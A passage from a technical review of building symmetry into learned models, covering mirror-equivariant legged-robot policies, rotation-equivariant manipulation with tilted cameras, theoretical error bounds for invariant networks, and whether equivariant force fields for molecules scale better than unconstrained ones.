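| Plain PPO | One side | 43.40 ± 1.73 | 44.47 | 199.96 |
| Plain PPO | Both sides | 61.18 ± 7.56 | 69.63 | 12.25 |
| Augmentation | One side | 54.39 ± 32.56 | 86.98 | 3.02 |
| Augmentation | Both sides | 50.24 ± 36.52 | 74.98 | 3.77 |
| Hard constraint | One side | 65.65 ± 23.16 | 87.96 | 0.98 |
| Hard constraint | Both sides | 59.92 ± 17.39 | 74.74 | 1.65 |

As its main result, the paper reports that the hard constraint raises mean success by 4.47 percentage points. That is the difference between an equivariant policy trained on one side (65.65%) and plain PPO trained on both (61.18%). When both methods trained on both sides, the equivariant policy averaged 59.92%, slightly below plain PPO. Each method had only three runs, with widely spread results, so the table doesn't establish which has the higher mean success.

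The effect on balance is much clearer. With training on both sides, imbalance was 12.25 for plain PPO and 1.65 for the equivariant policy. At these success rates, the gap between left and right doors was about 7.5 points for plain PPO and about 1 point for the equivariant policy. The two policies differed less when the robot started at tilted angles it had not seen in training, with imbalances of 3.45 for plain PPO and 0.32 for the equivariant policy.

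The constraint's effect is clearest when the robot trains on only one side. Plain PPO's imbalance was almost 200, so it opened almost no doors on the unfamiliar side. If the test used equal numbers of left and right doors, its 43.40% average means it opened about 87% of doors on the side it had practiced. The equivariant policy's average was lower than that but applied to both sides, and its best run reached 87.96%. The constraint let the robot transfer its skill to the side it had never seen, but didn't improve its performance on the side it had practiced.

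Surprisingly, the equivariant policy did better when trained on doors of one side than on both. Su and colleagues attribute this to domain randomization, which varies properties such as joint friction between simulated robots so that the policy can handle a range of conditions. A simulated robot with more friction in its left legs breaks the first symmetry condition. If the policy is trained only on right-hand doors, nothing in the data contradicts the mirrored experience, but experience with left-hand doors can contradict it.

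The explanation is plausible but incomplete. *Beyond Topology* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conditions apply to the whole distribution of robots. If stiff left legs are as common as stiff right ones, the distribution is still symmetric and an equivariant policy can still be optimal. Individual lopsided robots might make learning noisier without making the constraint wrong. The difference between one-sided and two-sided training is also only 5.7 points, well within the spread between runs.

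### From the simulator to the floor

Su and colleagues then ran the policies on physical robots without further training. Plain PPO failed on both tasks they tried. In the door task, its lopsided gait could not keep the robot upright. The equivariant policy, trained only on right-hand doors, opened left-hand doors too. The augmented policy tended to rely on one front leg and pushed weakly.

Augmentation did best at turning on the hind legs. Both symmetric methods could turn the robot 90 degrees in either direction, but augmentation was noticeably more stable and succeeded in 9 of 10 trials.

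Su and colleagues suggest that plain PPO failed because its gait depended on the simulator's contact model. This fits the fact that the gait worked in simulation but failed on the floor, and it would make the limp a proxy rather than just an awkward gait. A more direct test would be to change the contact model and see whether the limp still earned as much reward.

### Why uneven hardware can favor a soft constraint

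Real robots are never exactly symmetric. If the left motors deliver 10% less torque than the right ones, the robot needs larger commands on the left in every situation to walk straight. A mirror-equivariant policy cannot give them, because any extra command to the left leg in one state requires the same extra command to the right leg in the mirrored state. A soft constraint lets the policy depart from this slightly incorrect symmetry.

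Su and colleagues use this to explain their turning results. Pushing a door depends mostly on the symmetry of the task, so small differences between the legs matter little, whereas balancing on two legs depends almost entirely on the symmetry of the body. Mittal and colleagues suggest something similar about ANYmal, a four-legged robot with an uneven payload and worn motors. With an augmented policy the robot climbed boxes, while under plain PPO its fast turns often caused missteps and disrupted its perception system. Mittal and colleagues did not test a hard constraint, though.

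This explanation is incomplete, because a soft constraint lets a policy adapt to an asymmetry only if the asymmetry appears in training. If the simulator varies both sides alike, the policy can't learn from training which leg will be weaker on the real robot. The augmented policy may have adapted to an asymmetry in the simulated body, or it may have been more robust for some other reason.

Later hardware tests gave mixed results. Wei and colleagues had a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot follow a figure-eight course. Its average velocity error was 0.217 meters per second with augmentation, 0.222 with plain PPO and 0.301 with an equivariant network of the kind Su and colleagues used. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, they used a different training algorithm and found the opposite order. The error was 0.170 with the equivariant network, 0.185 with neither constraint and 0.191 with augmentation.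 They tested only one course on the Go2 and one commanded speed on the G1, so the results don't settle which constraint is better on uneven hardware.

Asymmetries can also come from the surroundings. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) lists obstructed views and lopsided environments among the causes. It also warns that a local error can spread, because training estimates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it.

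### Humanoids, and networks shaped like the robot

Much of the work since 2025 has moved to humanoids. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built a hard mirror constraint into a controller for the G1. In simulation, the unconstrained controller took average steps of 0.13 meters with one foot and 0.25 with the other. Its velocity error was 16.43 centimeters per second, which fell to 13.91 with a symmetry penalty and 9.85 with the hard constraint. The penalty made the step lengths more similar, but the robot still tended to drift left. When an ordinary critic replaced the invariant one and the policy stayed equivariant, the error was 11.06, so the invariant critic contributed too. Tests on the physical robot generally agreed with the simulation.

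PhoneBot's results show that a soft constraint can also nearly eliminate a limp. Training on mirrored examples cut the relative difference in torque between the robot's left and right legs from 0.205 to 0.034, averaged over five runs. The difference between the robot's movement and its mirrored counterpart fell from 0.254 to 0.003 radians. Hou and colleagues took these measurements in simulation, with noise and random variation switched off.

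The hard constraint can make training less reliable. Wei and colleagues trained seven kinds of controller for the Go2, five times each, and checked whether the final policies could get past the first 50 steps of a simulated walk. All five plain PPO policies passed, but only two of the five with the standard equivariant network did. They also designed a controller that combines mirror equivariance with a graph network, in which information passes between joints along the robot's physical connections, and all five of its policies passed. On the simulated figure-eight, this design had a velocity error of 0.061 meters per second, compared with 0.084 for plain PPO. It had about a third as many parameters as plain PPO but took twice as long to train.

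One comparison network was built with the wrong symmetry. It treated the four legs as interchangeable, although front and back legs do different jobs and mirroring a leg reverses the direction of some of its joints. Its error in following the figure-eight was 0.089, slightly worse than plain PPO's. Adding correctly mirrored training examples raised the error to 0.293. Wei and colleagues think the examples conflicted with the built-in constraint and could not remove it.

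They also disabled one joint at a time, with left and right faults equally common in training. A robot with a broken leg should walk unevenly, and an equivariant policy can do so because its input is no longer symmetric. The policy's input doesn't identify the broken joint, but the policy can often infer it from the last 0.6 seconds of joint movements and actions. Its response to a broken left knee must then mirror its response to a broken right one. The graph-based equivariant policy earned the most reward for faults in all three joint types, including 9.4 for hip faults, compared with 4.8 for plain PPO.

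Other recent controllers extend the symmetry beyond the policy and critic. *SWAP* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's situation will develop. Their four-legged robot leapt a 2.13-meter gap and climbed a 1.63-meter platform, but these records do not show how much the symmetry helped. Stronger evidence comes from policies that trained only on terrain with obstacles on one side and then handled the mirrored terrain without retraining. *SKooP* (2026) similarly makes the network that encodes and predicts the robot's state equivariant. *SSR* (2026) combines the two kinds of constraint, using an equivariant encoder for camera images but augmentation for the policy. Mirroring the encoder's compact output takes much less computation than processing a mirrored image.

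A hard constraint can also handle an asymmetry that the robot can measure. In *ReACT*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to walk while carrying a weight in one hand. Their controller estimates the weight's force and torque and includes them in the input. Mirroring turns a weight in the left hand into a weight in the right, so an equivariant policy can still compensate in opposite directions for the two.

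But an equivariant policy can still veer left with a weight in the left hand and right with a weight in the right hand, because these errors are mirror images of each other. In simulation, one equivariant version received the load estimate as an ordinary input. Its average sideways speed varied by 0.19 to 0.25 meters per second across three conditions: no weight, 4 kilograms on the left and 4 kilograms on the right. The full system also adjusts its internal features according to the load, and its variation was about 0.01 or less. Training penalized both versions for moving differently under different loads. Without that penalty, the full system's variation rose to between 0.25 and 0.30. In 40 real navigation trials with 1.5 kilograms in one hand, the full system reached the goal every time, while an existing controller called FALCON collided every time. FALCON differs in many other ways,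 so the simulated comparisons are better evidence of what the symmetry contributed.

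## Robot arms when the assumed symmetry is inexact or wrong

If a robot arm can pick up a cup from a table, it should still be able to after someone turns the table by 90 degrees, by making the same movement turned by 90 degrees. Rotation about the vertical axis is therefore a natural symmetry to build into the arm's controller. But the camera usually views the table from an angle, so turning the objects changes the image in a way that rotating the image cannot reproduce.

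Suppose the camera looks down at 30 degrees to the horizontal, without perspective effects. Distances from left to right keep their length in the image, but distances away from the camera shrink by half, because sin 30° = 0.5. A block 10 centimeters to the right of the table's center appears 10 units to the right of the image's center. Rotating the scene a quarter turn counterclockwise moves the block to 10 centimeters beyond the table's center, where it appears 5 units above the image's center. Rotating the image instead puts the block 10 units above the center and makes it look tipped onto its side. Rotating the image matches rotating the scene only when the camera looks straight down.

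Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, call these operations the object transform and the image transform. The object transform is the true symmetry of the task, but building it into a network requires the camera angle and some projective geometry. The image transform needs only standard equivariant layers, but with a tilted camera it produces pictures of a table standing on edge. The camera never takes such pictures, so the symmetry is extrinsic. The researchers test whether building in this inexact symmetry still works better than building in none.

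### Three ducks

The first test used pairs of images of three toy ducks in different colors. In the second image, all the ducks had turned together by a multiple of 45 degrees, and the network had to identify which of the eight rotations it was. When the camera looks straight down, rotating both images together doesn't change the answer, so invariance to rotation is correct. The researchers then corrupted the images, for example by tilting the view. They compared an invariant network of 1.11 million parameters with an ordinary convolutional network of 1.28 million.

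The invariant network was more accurate under every corruption that left the symmetry extrinsic, especially when there were few training examples. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the images made it nearly as accurate, which suggests the advantage came from the symmetry and not from some other feature of the equivariant layers.

One corruption instead reversed the rotation label whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange duck in the first image, so 45 degrees clockwise became 45 degrees counterclockwise. This makes the symmetry incorrect, because rotating both images can move the yellow duck to the other side and so change the label, but an invariant network must give the same answer as before.

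The best possible accuracy follows from counting labels. Rotations of 0 and 180 degrees are their own opposites, so inverting them changes nothing. They make up 2/8 = 0.25 of the examples, and the network can get all of these right. For the other six rotations, imagine turning a pair of images through all eight positions. The yellow duck is on the left in four positions and on the right in the other four, so half of the orbit has one label and half has the opposite one. A single answer for the whole orbit is right half the time. This gives

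accuracy ≤ 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The invariant network's results matched this ceiling of 62.5%, and the ordinary network did better. Calculating the ceiling requires knowing how evenly the labels divide. A designer who knew only that these orbits contain two different labels could not rule out that the minority label occurs in just one of the eight positions. In that case, the ceiling would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 7/8, or about 91%.

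### Learning to manipulate from a tilted view

Wang and colleagues next trained simulated arms by reinforcement learning on five tasks: pulling blocks, pushing blocks, picking up a block, opening a drawer and putting a block in a bowl. The agent saw a color and depth image from a fixed, tilted camera. At each step it could move the gripper up to 5 centimeters along each axis, turn it up to 45 degrees and set how wide it opened. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent started with 20 to 100 demonstrations, depending on the task.

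The equivariant agent respected eight transformations of the image, the four quarter turns with and without a reflection. It had 2.29 million parameters, compared with 2.34 to 2.46 million for the four alternatives, and outperformed all four on every task. It also did so when the researchers replaced the tilted image with a reconstructed overhead view that had gaps where objects blocked the camera. Both it and the ordinary agent performed poorly without randomly cropped training images, so the symmetry did not replace this simpler augmentation.

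To measure the effect of the mismatch, the researchers lowered the camera from 90 degrees (directly overhead) to 15 degrees. They removed the floor pattern and all of the arm except the gripper, so that only the camera angle broke the symmetry. The equivariant agent got worse as the camera came down, especially between 30 and 15 degrees. The ordinary agent performed about equally well at all angles, except in pulling and pushing. It did better on those tasks with a lower camera, perhaps because the gripper's height was easier to see.

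One of the agent's seven nontrivial transformations probably stayed exact at every camera tilt. If the camera tilts straight forward, swapping left and right in the image is the same as mirroring the scene, whatever the angle. The ducks network used only rotations, though, so this can't explain its advantage.

In another experiment, at every step, the environment flipped the image left to right with 50% probability and then top to bottom with 50% probability. The gripper's correct movement did not change, but an equivariant agent must reverse its movement when the image flips. The equivariant agent could barely learn, while the ordinary agent still learned a useful policy. The ordinary agent could presumably detect a flip from the arm and the floor pattern.

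A milder mismatch did no such damage in seven simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A checkered floor and random stars in the background broke the symmetry, but the equivariant agent still learned faster on all seven.

### Majority labels and total dissent

The ceiling in the ducks task applies when an input and its transformed versions are equally common. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement in their 2023 theory. An invariant classifier's best answer for an orbit is the *majority label*, the one with the most probability in that orbit, even if it has less than half. The orbit's *total dissent* is the combined probability of its inputs with any other label. The classifier's error is at least the sum of the total dissent over all orbits, and a sufficiently flexible network can reach this bound.

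The paper's smallest example has four inputs, A, B, C and D, and a symmetry that swaps A with B and C with D. A has probability 0.3, B has probability 0.4, and their labels differ. C and D have the same label and share the remaining 0.3. An invariant classifier must give A and B the same label. Its best choice is B's label, which is wrong for A, so the first orbit has a dissent of 0.3. The second orbit has none, so the total dissent is 0.3, and no invariant classifier can have an error below that, however much data it trains on.

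For numerical outputs, the bound is the variance of the correct outputs within each orbit, as in the u and v example, with each input weighted by how common it is. If the correct output is 2 for one input and 6 for its mirror image, and the first is three times as common, the best shared output is 3 and the error is 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3.

An equivariant model's output can change within an orbit, but only in the prescribed way. A designer finds the model's error bound by undoing the transformation on each correct output and then taking the variance. This version of the bound holds for rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. In the experiment with random flips, suppose the gripper should move 5 centimeters to the right. The correct movement for the mirrored image is also 5 centimeters to the right, which becomes 5 centimeters to the left when the mirroring is undone. The two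 movements average to zero, so the agent minimizes squared error by not moving sideways at all, which would explain why it could barely learn.

Wang and colleagues tested each regression bound on 100 randomly generated functions. After training, the errors averaged 1.002 times the bound for invariant networks and 1.001 times for equivariant ones.

They also tested the classification bound on printed digits, with a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. The bound assumes that an upside-down 9 is identical to a 6, so the network can't tell them apart. Each digit makes up a tenth of the data, so the predicted ceiling is 90% accuracy. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary one. It probably beat the ceiling because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the invariant network also did worse than the ordinary one on some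 digits that are distinct in print. Its accuracy on 2s was 91.8%, against 98.6% for the ordinary network, because a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5.

In one experiment, a robot arm either stacked a triangular block on a cube or sorted two objects, always pushing the red cube to the left and the yellow triangle to the right. In the stacking task, mirroring the scene should mirror the movement. A mirror-equivariant policy can't do the sorting task reliably, because it can't tell left from right. If a fraction c of the trials are stacking, the policy can succeed at all of those and half of the rest, so its highest possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, or 75% when the two tasks are equally common. As c varied, the equivariant policy's success rate followed this line closely, while the ordinary policy's stayed roughly constant.

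### Harm that the bounds miss

A purely extrinsic symmetry has a lower bound of zero, but it can still do harm, as in the earlier example of four points in three dimensions. In that example, the invariant linear model can perfectly fit 14 of the 16 ways to give each point one of two labels, so the harm arises only if the task happens to use one of the other two.

Wang and colleagues found a larger effect in a modified sorting task. They colored the left and right sides of the workspace in shades of gray, numbered 1 to 10 in order of brightness. The left side always had an odd-numbered shade and the right side an even-numbered one. Mirroring an image puts the even shade on the left, which never occurs in the task, so the symmetry is extrinsic and no longer rules out a perfect policy. The ordinary policy succeeded in 99.5% of trials and the equivariant one in only 71.5%.

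The intended feature here was which side is left. The ordinary network could read this directly from position in the image. The symmetry constraint ruled that out, so the equivariant network had to learn which shades belong to which side, a much more complicated rule. The constraint therefore made the intended feature harder to learn, the opposite of what a designer would want. In the tilted-camera tasks, by contrast, rotating the image preserved much of the information about how the objects were arranged relative to one another.

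### What a designer can work out before training

To calculate the bounds, a designer needs the group, which they chose, and the frequency and correct output of each input. The task description sometimes provides enough information about the inputs and outputs. For example, the rule for sorting blocks shows that mirroring reverses the correct answer, so the designer can calculate the ceiling from the proportion of sorting trials, without any training.

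In most tasks, the designer has only a sample of labeled inputs. Photographs are almost never exact rotated copies of one another, so each orbit in the sample usually has a single member and the measured dissent is zero, even if the symmetry is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is that it requires information beyond such a sample, including how common each input is. The designer can partly remedy this by transforming some examples and asking people whether the labels still hold, but must also judge whether the transformed inputs would ever occur.

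A constrained network with a ceiling below 100% may still be the better choice when examples are few, because an ordinary network may do worse than a constrained network at its ceiling. A ceiling of 100% doesn't guarantee that the intended feature will be easy to learn, as the shaded workspace showed. The bounds also assume that the data distribution stays the same, so they can't be used to predict what happens when a proxy no longer matches the intended feature.

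### Choosing better inputs and coordinates

More recent manipulation policies mostly learn by imitating demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, a widely used method, generates a short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Equivariant Diffusion Policy*, by Wang, Hart and colleagues, makes this process equivariant to rotations about the vertical axis. On 12 simulated tasks from the MimicGen benchmark, the average success rate was 21.9 percentage points higher than with the original method.

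Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the tilted-camera problem in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy* by mounting the camera on the gripper and describing each movement relative to the gripper's current position. If the gripper and all the objects move or turn together, neither the camera's image nor the correct relative movement changes. An ordinary network then has the right symmetry without anyone needing to know the viewing angle. In practice the symmetry was only approximate, because the network also received the gripper's absolute position, which the researchers kept for the useful information it carries.

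With the gripper camera alone, relative movements raised average success on the 12 MimicGen tasks from 40.8% to 46.7%. Replacing the image encoder with an equivariant one raised it to 55.8%. An encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs reached 57.3%, and averaging its output over eight rotations raised that to 61.4%. The simpler design, with one color camera, came close to the fully equivariant policy, which reached 63.9% with four depth cameras. The simpler design took about twice as long to train as the original Diffusion Policy.

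Success also depended on factors other than symmetry. Describing each movement relative to the previous one gives the same invariance in theory, but average success was only 37.9%, lower than with absolute movements. The gripper camera also misses parts of the scene. In a long coffee-making task, adding an external camera raised success from 30.7% to 80.0%, even though that camera lacks the gripper camera's exact symmetry.

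Some designs use soft constraints instead. During training, *Pix2Act* (2026) rotates the images from two gripper cameras together with movements expressed in image coordinates, and separately transforms the head camera's view. This encourages equivariance to the rotations and invariance to the changes in the head camera's view. *EquiBim* (2026) applies a left-right symmetry to two-armed robots during training and works with many existing policies.

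### Correcting the view

Vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot movements, are a harder case because they rely on large pretrained networks that are not equivariant. *EquiVLA* (2026) adds rotation equivariance to such models through an equivariant adapter and action generator. *SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an equivariant action generator with an explicit correction for the tilted camera.

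In SAVLA, a small network estimates how far the scene has turned, and the system warps the image to show the table turned back by that angle. The warp uses the known camera position and the plane of the table, so it approximates the object transform rather than simply rotating the image. A frozen pretrained network then processes the warped image. The system also rotates a set of reference points on the table by the estimated angle, and the action generator combines these points with the pretrained network's features.

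Li and colleagues compared SAVLA with GR00T N1.5, a model with the same pretrained network but an ordinary action generator. On one set of LIBERO benchmark tasks, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 91.6% of the time in the original orientation. Its average success rate fell sharply when the researchers rotated the scene, which suggests that it had relied on the orientation in the demonstrations as a proxy. The table gives success rates for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and for larger ones.

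| Policy | Up to 30° (%) | 35° and 45° (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 41.5 | 1.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, trained on warped images | 69.1 | 24.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, trained on re-rendered views | 74.5 | 59.2 |
| SAVLA | 90.4 | 64.5 |

The re-rendered views came from the same 13 angles as the main test, yet this augmentation did worse than SAVLA, which had seen no rotated demonstrations. SAVLA needed both its view correction and its equivariant action generator. It scored 63.5% without the generator and 46.0% without the correction.

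Most of the remaining error came from the warp, which is exact only for points on the table's surface and misplaces anything above it. Giving the system the true angle raised success only from 90.4% to 90.9%, but giving it the true unrotated view raised success to 97.3%. The gain also depended on the task. On long tasks with several stages, SAVLA averaged 25.4% under rotation, compared with 22.7% for GR00T N1.5. On a physical arm in the original orientation, SAVLA succeeded in 43 of 60 trials, compared with 37 for GR00T N1.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

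### Local errors and leftover symmetries

A symmetry can also hold in most situations and fail in a few, for example where an obstacle blocks a rotated movement. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* bounds how far off the estimated values can be once these local errors spread. If assuming the symmetry causes an error of at most δ in a single update of the estimated values, the final values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's future reward. With γ = 0.99, that is 100δ.

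The paper tested this on a simulated UR5e industrial arm that had to move its gripper to a given position and orientation. Collisions, contact with the floor and joint limits broke the rotational symmetry. Training became unstable or collapsed with strict equivariance and with an approximate version of it. The paper's method learned where the symmetry failed and used an unconstrained policy there. It remained stable and earned the most reward, mainly by relying on the unconstrained policy. On a simpler reaching task with a fixed gripper orientation, strict equivariance did about as well as the paper's method.

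Sometimes a good choice of coordinates supplies most of the symmetry, so the architecture can add little. In *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, Sevincel (2026) trained networks to plan collision-free paths among 40 obstacles. With ordinary coordinates, 14.6% of the paths avoided every obstacle, compared with 15.6% for a straight line from start to goal. Sevincel then placed the origin midway between start and goal and pointed one axis along the line between them, which raised the networks' figure to 51.1%.

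These coordinates account for every shift and rotation of the problem except a roll about the line from start to goal. Sevincel tried to enforce this remaining symmetry with augmentation, averaging and an equivariant network. Each raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, although the equivariant network reached any given success rate two to three times sooner. Giving the original network the distance and direction from each point on the path to the nearest obstacle raised the success rate by 40.0 points, slightly more than the change of coordinates did.

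## Force fields for atoms and the cost of symmetry at scale

Rotating a molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. This symmetry is exact, unlike the mirror symmetry of a robot's body. Chemists calculate energies and forces from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory, but the calculations are slow, so they train neural networks on the results and use the networks to supply the forces in simulations. Such a network is called a *force field*, or interatomic potential.

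The intended feature here is the arrangement of the atoms relative to one another. The proxy is any dependence on the coordinate frame, the arbitrary choice of where the x, y and z axes point. If each molecule appears in the training data in only one orientation, a network can fit its energy with a rule that uses the atoms' x-coordinates and gives a different answer when the molecule is rotated. Researchers agree on which symmetry is correct, but they dispute whether building it in is still worth the effort when data and computing power are plentiful.

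### Scalars, vectors and tensors

Most force fields use message passing, which Lippmann and Hamprecht explain in their tutorial. The network keeps a list of numbers for each atom and updates it, layer by layer, with messages from nearby atoms. A message depends on the neighbor's position relative to the atom, so shifting the whole molecule doesn't change the messages. The network adds up the messages, so the order of the atoms doesn't matter either. Rotations are harder to handle, and *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compares four networks that handle them differently.

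The unconstrained network receives each relative position as three raw coordinates. A quarter turn moves a neighbor from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and the network has to learn from data that these two inputs require matching outputs.

GemNet-OC uses distances, the angles between bonds, and the twist angles defined by four atoms. These don't change when the molecule rotates, so any energy computed from them is invariant too. The model can compute a neighbor's contribution to the force by multiplying an invariant number by the direction to that neighbor. If the number is 0.2 and the neighbor lies along the x-axis, the contribution is (0.2, 0, 0). After a quarter turn toward the y-axis, it becomes (0, 0.2, 0), so the force rotates with the molecule.

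EGNN stores vectors and rotation-invariant numbers for each atom. Each layer updates the vectors by adding multiples of the differences between neighboring atoms' vectors. It computes the multipliers from the two atoms' invariant numbers and the lengths of those differences, so rotating the molecule leaves the multipliers unchanged and the updated vectors rotate with the molecule.

eSEN stores tensors of higher order. A tensor of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, which mix with one another in a fixed way when the molecule turns. A scalar (order 0) has one component, a vector (order 1) has three, and a tensor of order 4 has nine. Higher orders capture finer angular detail. Suppose an atom has six identical neighbors, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes. The six direction vectors add up to zero, so their sum contains no information about how the group of six is turned. According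 to Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, the lowest order above zero that doesn't cancel in this arrangement is 4.

This detail takes a lot of computation. With the standard method of multiplying tensors, the amount grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 multiplies it by 64. eSEN reduces the computation by first rotating each pair of atoms into a standard direction, which makes most of the terms become zero.

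### The case for leaving symmetry to the data

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh present this as a common objection to built-in symmetry, since a large enough network can learn the symmetry by itself. Many studies of scaling have also found that changing the architecture multiplies the error by a constant without changing how fast it falls with scale. On that view, building in a symmetry lowers the error but doesn't make it fall any faster.

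Abbott and colleagues argue for flexible networks in chemistry. Designers adopted equivariant networks when data sets were small, and data sets are now far larger. Flexible networks learn physical symmetries if their training examples include random rotations. These networks also replace tensor multiplication with attention, the core operation in language models, and the computation attention requires doesn't depend on the angular order of the output. Prominent systems use this approach, including the protein model AlphaFold 3.

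Abbott and colleagues also argue that constrained networks can make the intended feature harder to learn, because designers usually cut off the tensors at a low order to save computation. They trained versions of MACE, an equivariant network, to predict part of the matrix that describes the electrons in gold, where each atom's surroundings have nearly the same symmetry as the six-neighbor example. The matrix has components up to order 6. They trained each version on one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others. Versions that could not reach a component's order failed to fit it. Versions that reached it only by multiplying lower-order tensors fitted it, but on new structures they often did no better than predicting zero. A version with all the necessary orders generalized well even when it was small, so the problem was the cutoff, not the symmetry. However, removing the cutoff means the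 network again needs much more computation.

Only some symmetries are candidates for learning. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry. The estimate assumes that the copies must cover space at a resolution of 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of an atom).

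- For shifts of a crystal whose repeating cell is 10 ångströms wide, the network needs 100³ copies, or a million.
- For reorderings of 30 neighbors, it needs 30!, which is about 3 × 10³².
- For rotations, an atom 4 ångströms from the center can land anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 201 square ångströms, which gives about 20,000 copies.
- For inversion, which reverses all three coordinates of every atom, it needs two.

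Even "unconstrained" force fields build in shifts and reorderings, so the dispute is only about rotations and inversion. The figure for rotations is too low because it follows only one atom. A rotation can also twist the structure about the line from the center to that atom, and counting those twists at the same resolution raises the figure to about 5 million. Networks learn rotations anyway, so they must generalize between orientations much further apart than the spacing used in this count.

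### Rigid bodies

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier test of the scaling argument that used falling and colliding objects instead of atoms. The data came from 400,000 simulated scenes, each with 3 to 10 rigid objects. A network received the objects' shapes and positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. Gravity would normally single out one direction, so the researchers supplied its direction as an input and rotated it along with the scene.

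They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer of similar structure. Both models ignored the order of their inputs, so the main difference was whether symmetry under shifts, rotations and reflections was built in. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). For each budget, the researchers tried several splits between network size and training length.

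The lowest achievable loss followed a power law, L = F/C^γ, where C is the amount of compute and the *exponent* γ sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, but the difference was within the uncertainty. The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every level of compute. To match it, the standard transformer would need roughly 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much compute.

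Most of that advantage could disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealized operations, and two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. The equivariant network performs many small operations that use processors inefficiently, though better software might fix this.

Data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the examples, could make up for a shortage of examples but not of compute. The researchers fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the standard transformer fell far behind the equivariant network, but it caught up when it trained with augmentation and passed through the data thousands of times. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its lead.

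### Exponents that depend on the architecture

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a stronger result for molecules. They trained their four networks, at a range of sizes, for one pass through 34 million electrically neutral molecules and measured the errors in energy and forces on 27,000 others. The data exponent in the table describes how loss falls with more molecules when the network is large enough not to limit performance. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, since halving the loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much of a resource whose exponent is γ.

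| Network | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Data to halve the loss | Compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.142 | 9.4 times | about 130 times |
| EGNN (vectors) | 0.39 | 0.173 | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC (distances and angles) | 0.50 | 0.255 | 4 times | 15 times |
| eSEN (higher-order tensors) | 0.75 | 0.403 | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

Because the exponents differ, the gap between the networks widens as they grow. To cut its loss to a quarter, the unconstrained network would need about 17,000 times as much compute, while eSEN would need about 31 times as much. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical processors, so the ranking does not depend on idealized operation counts. They conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the network to discover, especially at large scale.

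Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested a soft constraint. The unconstrained network had to predict the correct energy and forces for each molecule and for five randomly rotated copies, and the errors on the copies were added to the loss as a symmetry penalty. Because this penalty compares each prediction with the correct answer, it amounts to data augmentation. The compute exponent did not change. The network benefited slightly more from additional data, but each training example took six times as much computation. By the paper's formula, this raises the loss for a given amount of compute by about 29%. They also tried penalizing the network's sensitivity to tiny rotations, but training became unstable.

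Augmentation did help when data were scarce. The researchers trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Without rotated copies, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. Adding the copies restored the earlier exponent of about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing with compute. Averaging the trained network's predictions over several rotations lowered the loss by a constant factor, but the benefit soon leveled off.

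### What else differs between the networks

The three constrained networks all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their compute exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN, the simplest constrained one, accounts for only 0.031 of the total difference of 0.261. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the highest tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4, the exponent improved, although both versions are equally symmetric. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how finely a network can describe angles. High-order tensors are one way to do this, but the experiment doesn't rule out an unconstrained network that does it another way.

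Existing theory doesn't explain the gap either. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, which leaves 78 coordinates after ignoring their position in space. Ignoring rotations removes only three more. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula for learning rates, removing those three would raise an exponent from 0.50 to about 0.51. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point and call for a new theory.

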